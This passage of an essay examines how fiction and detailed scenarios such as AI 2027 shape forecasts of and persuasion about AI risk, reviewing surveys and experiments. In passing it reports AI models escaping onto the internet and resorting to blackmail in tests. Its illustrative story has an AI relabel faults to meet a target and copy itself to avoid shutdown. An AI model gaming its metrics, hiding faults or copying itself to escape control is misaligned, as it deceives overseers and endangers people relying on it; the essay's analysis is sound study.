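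But the scenarios had consequences regardless of what the analysts believed. They led to missiles being kept ready for launch and, according to Montgomery and Nelson, to a chain of command designed for speed, which gives a president little time to find out that a warning is false. Planning for a surprise attack also means training people and adapting equipment to look for that particular threat. Officials trained to spot a surprise attack will presumably see more apparent signs of one, which could make the scenario seem to have been right.

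An accidental war has less of a plot than a surprise attack, because nobody plans it and there is no enemy to outwit. RAND's analysts could have corrected their priorities by writing more scenarios in which war began with a faulty warning or a misunderstood order. They would not have needed to agree on any probabilities to do this.

### What AI researchers read

There is little evidence on whether fiction affects AI researchers' threat models. The 2018 dissertation *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research* said that studies of how computer scientists use science fiction were scarce and relied mostly on scattered oral accounts.

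In the pilot study *What AI researchers read*, the literary scholar Sarah Dillon and her co-author Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. They identified six areas in which literature plays a role: what researchers study, why they chose the career, how they form a community, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine the societies their work might lead to.

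One researcher in *Tell me what you read (or watch)* (Dillon, 2022) wanted to become an expert in robot minds because of Isaac Asimov's stories. Another said William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* hadn't given his team its research ideas but had made them think about a cooler interface. A third, who worked on computers that respond to emotion, thought Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of people. One major AI research centre had named two common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and a researcher there took this as a sign that she should read them.

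How researchers imagine future societies matters most for good-story bias. The researchers mentioned Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in comfort alongside very powerful machines, and Kim Stanley Robinson's trilogy about settling Mars, so fiction could make researchers too hopeful as well as too afraid. But the interviews were about what researchers read and how they thought it had affected them, and people often misjudge what has influenced them. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard didn't measure how likely the researchers thought any danger was, or compare them with colleagues who read no fiction. Twenty people from one country also can't represent the field, and Dillon says the six categories need further testing.

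Dillon also warns that stories about direct influence are often apocryphal. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though people often say he invented it in his fiction. She does give one real case, in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky spent six months with scientists at a national laboratory trying unsuccessfully to design a pulley for a space elevator, an idea from one of Clarke's stories.

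For a 2022 study, Feher and Veres interviewed members of Hungary's Artificial Intelligence Coalition. Vicsek and Pinter report that these interviewees brought up science fiction when they discussed how AI might go wrong, much as the Budapest students did. This doesn't show that they expected those plots to come true.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) ran the closest thing to an experiment on AI experts. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts. One was a vivid account of the near future from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The others were a sober summary of the problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that was mostly about other technologies, and a magazine article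 that didn't mention catastrophe. Before and after reading, the experts rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the vivid account had no clearer effect than the magazine article. That is mildly reassuring, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text. With groups that small, comparing the final answers could reliably detect only differences of about one point or more on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but it could still miss a modest effect. None of the texts was fiction, and nobody gave a probability.

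Some experts in the survey were already suspicious of stories. When asked what was wrong with the text they had read, one answered, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another thought the biggest misconception about AI catastrophe was that machines will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in many movies. A third thought the biggest misconception was the focus on rogue AI, when slow harms to society could accumulate instead. Bostrom predicted almost exactly this kind of neglect.

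Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety research tended to be less worried. Only 21% knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different aims would all have reason to preserve themselves. He suggests that people often hear cartoonish versions of the danger, like *The Terminator*, and rarely hear the technical arguments. If so, fiction may lead some experts to underestimate the danger, because they dismiss the film's version and think they have answered the technical arguments too. But the link between knowledge and worry was weak, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to read about the subject.

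### *AI 2027* as a test case

Forecasters rarely publish a full story together with their probabilities. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published both in *AI 2027*, so the two can be compared. They first wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people acted out parts of the future, and collected comments from over 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the result in a more engaging style.

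The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, objected that the writing was doing the work that evidence should have done. He was reminded of Linda the bank teller. The story depends on a series of long shots, he argued, and nobody had given a probability for each. He supposed that there were eight, that each had a 5% chance, and that they were independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 1 in 26 billion

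Marcus called these odds generous and concluded that the darkest ending was "indistinguishable from zero". He is right that the whole story is very unlikely, as any detailed story about several years of world events must be. But his figure depends heavily on independence. Once AI systems are very good at AI research, for example, further advances become easier to make. Suppose that the first step has a 5% chance, but that each of the other seven has a 50% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is then:

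0.05 × 0.5⁷ ≈ 1 in 2,560

This is ten million times Marcus's figure, although the first step is equally unlikely in both. Anyone can make an event look almost impossible by dividing it into enough steps and ignoring that success at one makes the next more likely.

Marcus also moved between claiming that one late step would delay the whole timetable and claiming that the scenario would fail if one step never happened. If the timetable slips by four years, the prediction has failed, but the same danger may still arrive. People could also lose control of AI by a route that involves none of the eight steps.

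Kokotajlo and colleagues knew that they were describing only one of many possible futures, but they gave two main reasons for doing so. Writing out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. A concrete story also lets people see years later who was right, while claims about the future are often too vague to check. They compared their scenario to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script.

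The second reason has held up well. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the speed in the scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. Nobody could have made such a calculation for a forecast that AI would soon be "transformative". But the accuracy of a scenario's early predictions is only weak evidence about whether its ending will come true.

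The first reason is harder to assess. When a scenario teaches you something, you may come to see an outcome as more likely than you had thought, but the same thing happened to Tetlock's foxes. The authors wrote a second, more hopeful ending and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. However, both endings start from roughly the same premises, so writing the second didn't test those premises.

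### The story and the probabilities

Many readers seem to have taken the title of AI 2027 as a forecast that superhuman AI would arrive that year. The authors added a note in November 2025 to prevent this misunderstanding. When they published the story, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI (AI that can do most things as well as people can) to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

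A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive and still think it probably won't arrive by then. Suppose someone gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is only 26%, and it doesn't pass 50% until 2029. A story has to give a single year, and readers remember it. Marcus pointed out that the technical appendix was much less certain than the story. Only one of the appendix's three forecasts gave at least a 50% chance of superhuman coding by 2027.

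The forecasters have kept changing their probabilities while the story has stayed the same. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasters' dates only slightly earlier. The dates moved much further in November, when the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Before that, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, they also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

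The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI responsible for most of the increase. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality about five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. These forecasters had spent years imagining rapid progress and still underestimated it, which is the opposite of what we would expect from good-story bias.

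This is only one case, and it doesn't show that writing the story had no effect on the forecasters. Their new forecast returns to the year in their title, and we don't know what they would have believed if they had never written the story. METR's estimate was also rough, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the usual speed. But the forecasters gave reasons that other people can check. They used several methods, most of which extend recent trends, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

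The update also weakens Marcus's calculation, because the forecasters now think that one of the story's most important steps is more likely than not. But it doesn't make the whole story likely, because the story includes many other events. For the same reason, critics who show that the whole story is improbable haven't shown that this step is.

### What forecasters can do

The most common advice is to write several scenarios, and some experimental evidence supports it. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained one outcome became less biased towards it if they then explained a different plausible one. But Tetlock's experts considered many futures and still made mistakes, so forecasters also need to check their probabilities.

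Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. She then imagines four separate ways it could break up and gives them 12%, 11%, 9% and 8%. These add up to 40%, but she lowers her estimate for staying together only to 75%, so her probabilities total 115%.

| | Before | After | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 80% | 75% | 65% |
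| Canada breaks up | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| *Total* | *100%* | *115%* | *100%* |

Her figures add up to 115%, and dividing each by 1.15 brings the total back to 100%. But the chance of a break-up is still 35% after rescaling, up from 20% before she started imagining. Rescaling makes her figures consistent but doesn't remove the effect of the exercise.

Forecasters should therefore write down their estimates before they begin. The expert can then ask what she learned that justifies the extra 15 points. If she discovered a legal route to secession she had never considered, some increase is reasonable. If she already knew all four routes and has only pictured them more clearly, she should go back to about 20%. A colleague who hasn't worked on the scenarios could make a separate estimate for comparison.

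Forecasters should give a probability to everything they haven't described. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people lists of reasons why a car might not start. When the lists left out major causes, people barely raised their estimates for "all other problems". Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake. A list of AI futures will have much bigger gaps than a list of car faults, so the entry for "something else" should probably be large. Forecasters can treat a very small figure there as a sign that they have mistaken the futures they described for all the possible ones.

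Scenario writers can also help readers by printing probabilities beside the story. *AI 2027* could have given, at each major step, the chance of reaching that point by that date and the chance of reaching it at all. Readers would then have seen the first number shrink as the plot got more exciting.

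## Should people worried about AI persuade through fiction?

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* partly to work out what they expected. Other writers already believe that AI is dangerous and use fiction to convince people who don't. The novelist Max Harms defended this in the essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction* (2025), which he posted on LessWrong the day his novel about China and advanced AI came out. Although he had a book to sell, he was unusually frank about how fiction persuades.

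Much of Harms's evidence consists of anecdotes like the one about Reagan and *WarGames*. The most relevant concern *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. Several AI researchers credit it with drawing them into work on existential risk. One reader of the essay recalled a 2014 reunion of people interested in rational thinking, where half the group said they were there because of the book. The book clearly recruited some people, but we can't tell from a reunion how many readers it left unmoved or put off. Harms concedes that for each person who chose a career because of a story, several others had different reasons. He also allows that a genetic disposition may explain both his enjoyment of *Dune* and his transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits.

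Another novelist, who had made a living for five years from self-published variations on *Pride and Prejudice*, decided in 2020 to write about AI. The novelist first looked into when fiction changes policy, and found a useful parallel in climate novels. In surveys by the scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, readers who were already concerned about climate change became alarmed after reading such novels. People who thought climate change was a hoax rarely picked them up, and those who read them didn't change their minds. Some of the novels also left readers feeling too hopeless to act.

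Changes of mind may also wear off. Students who read *The Omnivore's Dilemma*, a non-fiction book about food, held different views from other students soon after reading it, but most of the difference had disappeared a year later. The novelist still thought fiction was worth writing for a cause like AI safety, where a few people who change careers or give a lot of money may achieve more than a slight shift in the opinions of millions.

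### Why stories persuade

Harms gives five reasons to expect fiction to change minds more than non-fiction. The first is that good fiction is full of detail, which triggers the conjunction fallacy. He suggests that people treat detail as a sign that the speaker has had contact with the real world, which is messy and full of surprises.

Specific details are often a good reason to believe a witness. Someone who remembers the pattern on a burglar's scarf has probably seen a burglar, because people who make up a burglary tend to keep it vague. But a novelist makes up the scarf too, so its pattern shows only that the author wrote with care.

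His other reasons are less awkward for an honest writer:

- Readers are less defensive, because they don't treat a character's opinions as an attack on their own. Harms could explore Chinese communism in his novel without arguing against it on every page.
- Stories hold attention. He has met many people who read the whole of *AI 2027* and would never have finished a technical paper half as long.
- Authors can settle disputed facts by decree. People argue about whether some AI systems want power or are only playing a part, but a novelist can pick one answer and explore what follows.
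- Stories work on people's feelings and sense of humour, and a good joke spreads further than a statistic.

A novel can hold readers' attention for 300 pages without making them feel attacked, and they can still judge its ideas well. But the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a scenario seem more likely, persuades people only by making them reason badly. If a novel's convincing detail leads a reader to believe in a real danger, the belief is true but the reader has no better grounds for it than before.

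Harms acknowledges this, calling all five "dual-use", meaning that they serve falsehood as well as truth, "with the possible exception of decreased defensiveness". Even that exception is doubtful, since a less defensive reader is less likely to catch a mistake.

### The same method works for false claims

As a hypothetical example, suppose people hear 100 true claims and 100 false ones. A good story persuades them of 30% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. A plain argument is easier to check, so it persuades them of 15% of the true claims but only 5% of the false ones.

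| | True claims believed | False claims believed | Share of beliefs that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Plain arguments | 15 | 5 | 75% |

Everyone who writes to persuade believes they are right, but telling a story instead of making an argument helps advocates more when they are wrong. It wins them six times as many converts, compared with twice as many when they are right.

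Opponents can also respond with stories of their own. *Uncle Tom's Cabin* hardened many Northern readers against slavery, but it also provoked Thomas Dixon to write novels that glorified the Ku Klux Klan, one of which became the film *The Birth of a Nation*.

Harms has been misled by fiction himself. Once, while talking to someone he wanted to impress at a party, he said that the Disney corporation didn't own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel a few years earlier and remembered it as a surprising fact.

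He thinks that such mistakes do the most harm where readers have little experience of their own, and that authors must debias their work as well as themselves. A story should leave readers better at predicting what really happens. Authors can simplify, as long as readers can tell it is deliberate. When authors are unsure about a point, they should draw attention to it and let readers think it through before resolving it in the plot.

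This last technique partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that a storyteller can't express uncertainty. The plot still has only one outcome, but readers have at least considered others.

Harms's answer relies on the author's conscience, which is its weakness. A careful novel and a careless one can look the same to someone who doesn't know the subject, so readers can't trust only the careful ones. Harms's answer also doesn't address sincere authors who are wrong.

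### Which danger will readers remember?

A story about AI catastrophe has to show a particular way it could happen. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares chose a virus. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes this part of the book as a "sci-fi parable" that presents one possible scenario, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares meant it. But a reader may remember the virus and forget that it was only an example. That reader would have the wrong threat model and might feel safe once governments tightened the rules for biology laboratories.

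*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of the book in Asterisk, mentions a "natural temptation" among AI safety advocates to welcome anything that makes the risk more prominent. People who give in to it are counting on the agenda effect and assuming the content effect will do no harm. In 1983 the content hardly mattered because Reagan could send a general to find out what the real danger was, which most readers of a novel can't do.

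Writers also can't be sure which lesson readers will draw. In one climate novel that Schneider-Mayerson studied, a main character betrays and murders another at the end. Conservative and moderate readers concluded that you can't trust anyone.

The best defense of persuading through fiction is that most people already have a picture of how AI could be dangerous, often from an old film. Harms complains that even recent fiction mostly shows an AI that behaves "like a weird human". A novel about a machine that resembles real ones could replace a bad picture with a better one, even if the new picture is too specific. This defense is weaker for readers who had no picture to begin with.

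### An easy way to dismiss the danger

More science fiction is unlikely to persuade critics who think fear of AI comes from it. The Spectator's reviewer called the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book urgent but "not well developed", and then pointed to the parables that open its chapters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) says in its subheading that tales of AI seeking survival and resources "say more about us" than about language models.

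A claim can resemble fiction and still be true, but people may disbelieve it because of the resemblance, and advocates who want to persuade them have to take that into account. Avoiding fiction may not help much, because critics also call forecasts and technical arguments fiction.

Since the summer of 2026, advocates have also been able to tell true stories. The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) reported that both companies had admitted that experimental models had got out onto the wider internet without their knowledge. A true account of such an incident can have suspense, characters and a clear chain of causes. Advocates can still mislead people by telling only the most dramatic incidents, but a sceptical reader can look up the others, whereas a novel's reader can't look up what else might have happened.

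### What happens if careful writers refuse?

Harms's last argument is that people will get their ideas about AI from stories anyway, so anyone who understands the subject should tell them an accurate story before "a more careless writer" misleads them.

Harms is probably right that the stories will appear with or without him. But a careful novel doesn't remove a careless one from the shops, and it competes at a disadvantage because, as Harms admits, respecting physics and economics can frustrate audiences. Anyone could also use the same argument, including a novelist who thinks that AI is harmless and wants to justify a charming book about a robot that saves the world.

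Persuading through fiction also takes skill. A commenter on Harms's essay pointed out that most educated people can write a readable essay, while bad fiction is "excruciating". The commenter also thought that stories persuade best when they aren't obviously trying to, and contrasted clumsy Soviet propaganda films with the American films that won people over without preaching. If the commenter is right, an AI researcher with no gift for fiction would do better to write an essay.

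Such a researcher could also advise skilled writers. Willis Ware improved *WarGames* by answering its two screenwriters' questions about telephone lines. In the 1980s a Harvard professor persuaded American television producers to put designated drivers, who stay sober to take their friends home, into existing programmes. One accurate detail about AI in a popular series may reach more people than a whole novel, and the audience doesn't have to accept a plot as a forecast.

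### Klurl's accurate guesses

A dispute over one of Yudkowsky's own stories shows how hard it is to use fiction fairly. *On Fleshling Safety* is a debate between two alien robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, about the creatures they may find on a planet. Yudkowsky introduces it as non-fiction written as a fictional dialogue. Klurl, whose position the story favours, gives hypothetical examples of such creatures. When the robots arrive, the planet turns out to be Earth, and the examples fit.

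A commenter accused Yudkowsky of generalizing from fictional evidence, a mistake Yudkowsky himself had named. In the story, Klurl comes across as the more reasonable debater and his guesses come true, so a reader may conclude that arguments like his lead to accurate predictions. But Klurl's success isn't evidence for this, because Yudkowsky invented both the guesses and the planet.

Another reader defended the story by arguing that Klurl's examples describe humans, who are real, so nobody can object that such creatures might be impossible. The critic replied that prayer and lottery wins are real too, but a story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery is still cheating.

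The defender accepted the lottery example and argued that a story's invented outcome is fair if it is typical of what would really happen. For example, a story in which someone fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is fair because classes usually help. The defender agreed that the match between Klurl's examples and Earth was a very unlikely coincidence, but said the story didn't rely on it, since Klurl denies several times that he can predict so precisely. The critic thought readers would take the lesson anyway, and that Yudkowsky could have included some near misses.

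Both have a point. The existence of humans is evidence that such creatures are possible, but not that someone could have described them in advance, which Yudkowsky made up. If Klurl had also made several wrong guesses, the story could have kept the first point without suggesting the second.

The defender's standard is a problem for anyone who writes to persuade, because readers can't judge whether an outcome is typical without knowing how the world works, and that is what they disagree about. They will find the story fair if they already share Yudkowsky's view of AI and think he has rigged it if they don't.

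### Three studies of persuasion

Nobody seems to have compared a novel about AI with an essay that makes the same case. Three studies from 2026 are similar enough that campaigners might be tempted to cite them.

Ashkinaze and colleagues had people write personal stories about a policy failure with help from an AI system. One comparison group read an expert's story on the same subject, and another used the same writing tool for something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. Compared with the irrelevant writing, the personal stories made the risk feel much closer, by 0.80 standard deviations for cuts to medical training and 0.90 for the attack on satellites.

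People's views on policy changed less reliably. On satellite security, the writers' support was 0.54 standard deviations higher than that of people who read the expert's story, so the average writer was more supportive than roughly 70% of those readers. On science funding, the gap was only 0.16, and the difference between the writers and people who wrote about topics such as celebrities was small enough to be chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect people already had firmer opinions about science funding.

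Detail didn't always help, although the conjunction fallacy might lead a novelist to expect it to. Some participants said the 14-month wait for a specialist made the story work, but complaints that the wait was too long to believe were about as prominent. One person found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

The experiments can't show that fiction persuades better than argument, because the people in the expert group also read a story and nobody read a plain argument for the policy. For science funding, the expert's story was a hopeful one about a girl whose cancer was cured, so the two groups differed in more than format. None of the stories was about AI, and people answered immediately after reading. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use their tool to make an invented risk feel close too.

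In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found little sign that it does. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and a report on tests in which AI systems resorted to blackmail.

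Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed, the issue that matters most to campaigners. All three texts were non-fiction, so the study shows that some opinions can change without a story. It doesn't show whether a story would have changed them more. Hou and colleagues also compared the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers.

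Kestin and Soares report that among the 89 attendees of the Harvard event who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk from AI rose from 50% to 70%. These figures make the change look bigger than it was, because they are midpoints of the ranges people chose from. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 attendees, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and 6 chose a lower one.

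The audience was also far from typical, having chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only about half of them answered both surveys. Their median estimate was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023, although people in the Harvard survey were told to assume that companies would go largely unhindered. Soares, the speaker, also co-authored the study.

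The event is very weak evidence about fiction. The book contains a story, but the survey measured the effect of a talk of about 13 minutes, a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and some questions. If anything, the event suggests, as the Doomsday packet does, that campaigners can change some minds without fiction. Field's small experiment on AI experts didn't find that a vivid account worked any better than duller texts.

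### Stories as training data

Companies train AI systems on text that includes stories in which AI turns on people, and some researchers worry that the systems learn to behave the same way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this a possible self-fulfilling prophecy and suggests filtering out "AI doom" data, though this might make the system less capable. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training small language models from scratch and asking them to choose between good and bad actions. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI cut this to 31%, adding documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. But after the further training that turns a model into an assistant, the model given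 extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The text they removed also included news and research, so the result isn't specific to fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic say that their model Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, though they mainly blame gaps in its safety training for its bad behaviour in tests. Training Claude on new stories about admirable AIs reduced that behaviour. Stories without AI may matter too, since *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that AI assistants also pick up traits from human characters. The worry applies to technical warnings as much as to novels, and AI companies can address it by changing their training data, so it is a weak reason for novelists to stop writing.

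### A test for honest use

Harms asks authors to debias their work, but authors need a way to tell whether they have succeeded. One test is whether a reader would keep the same estimate of the danger after learning why the author chose each element of the plot. If the author chose an event because the evidence points to it, the reader has no reason to change the estimate. But if the author chose it to add tension, the event is not evidence about the world, and the reader should drop any belief based on it.

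Suppose a novelist writes about a town whose water company puts an AI system in charge of maintenance and tells it to reduce the number of reported faults. The system relabels faults as routine checks. An engineer called Marta notices and rings her manager, who ignores her. That night a storm knocks out a pump that the system had passed as sound, and the children's hospital loses its water. When Marta tries to switch the system off, she finds that it has copied itself to another company's computers.

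The novelist then writes honest notes on the plot:

| Plot element | Why the novelist chose it | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| The system relabels faults | Real AI agents have cheated to get better scores | Keep the belief |
| The manager ignores Marta | Otherwise the story would end on page three | Drop any belief that managers usually ignore such warnings |
| The storm comes that night | It adds tension | Expect most hidden faults to do less damage |
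| The victims are sick children | Readers will care more | Leave the probability alone, and reconsider how bad a typical failure would be |
| The system copies itself | Experts disagree about this, and it made a better ending | Go back most of the way to the earlier estimate |

The story passes the test on its main point, that a system can meet its target by hiding problems, but fails on its ending. The novelist could cut the copying or add the kind of signal Harms recommends, such as having two engineers argue about whether the copying is possible before Marta finds out.

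A more reliable way to run the test than asking readers to revise their own estimates would be to give the story to one group of trial readers and only the notes to another, then ask both for probabilities. People who are told that a story contains errors still repeat some of them, so readers who saw both the story and the notes might keep a belief out of stubbornness. Suppose the two groups give similar answers about hidden faults, but those who read the story put the chance of a system copying itself at 25% and those who read the notes put it at 8%. The novelist would then know to rewrite the scene where the system copies itself.
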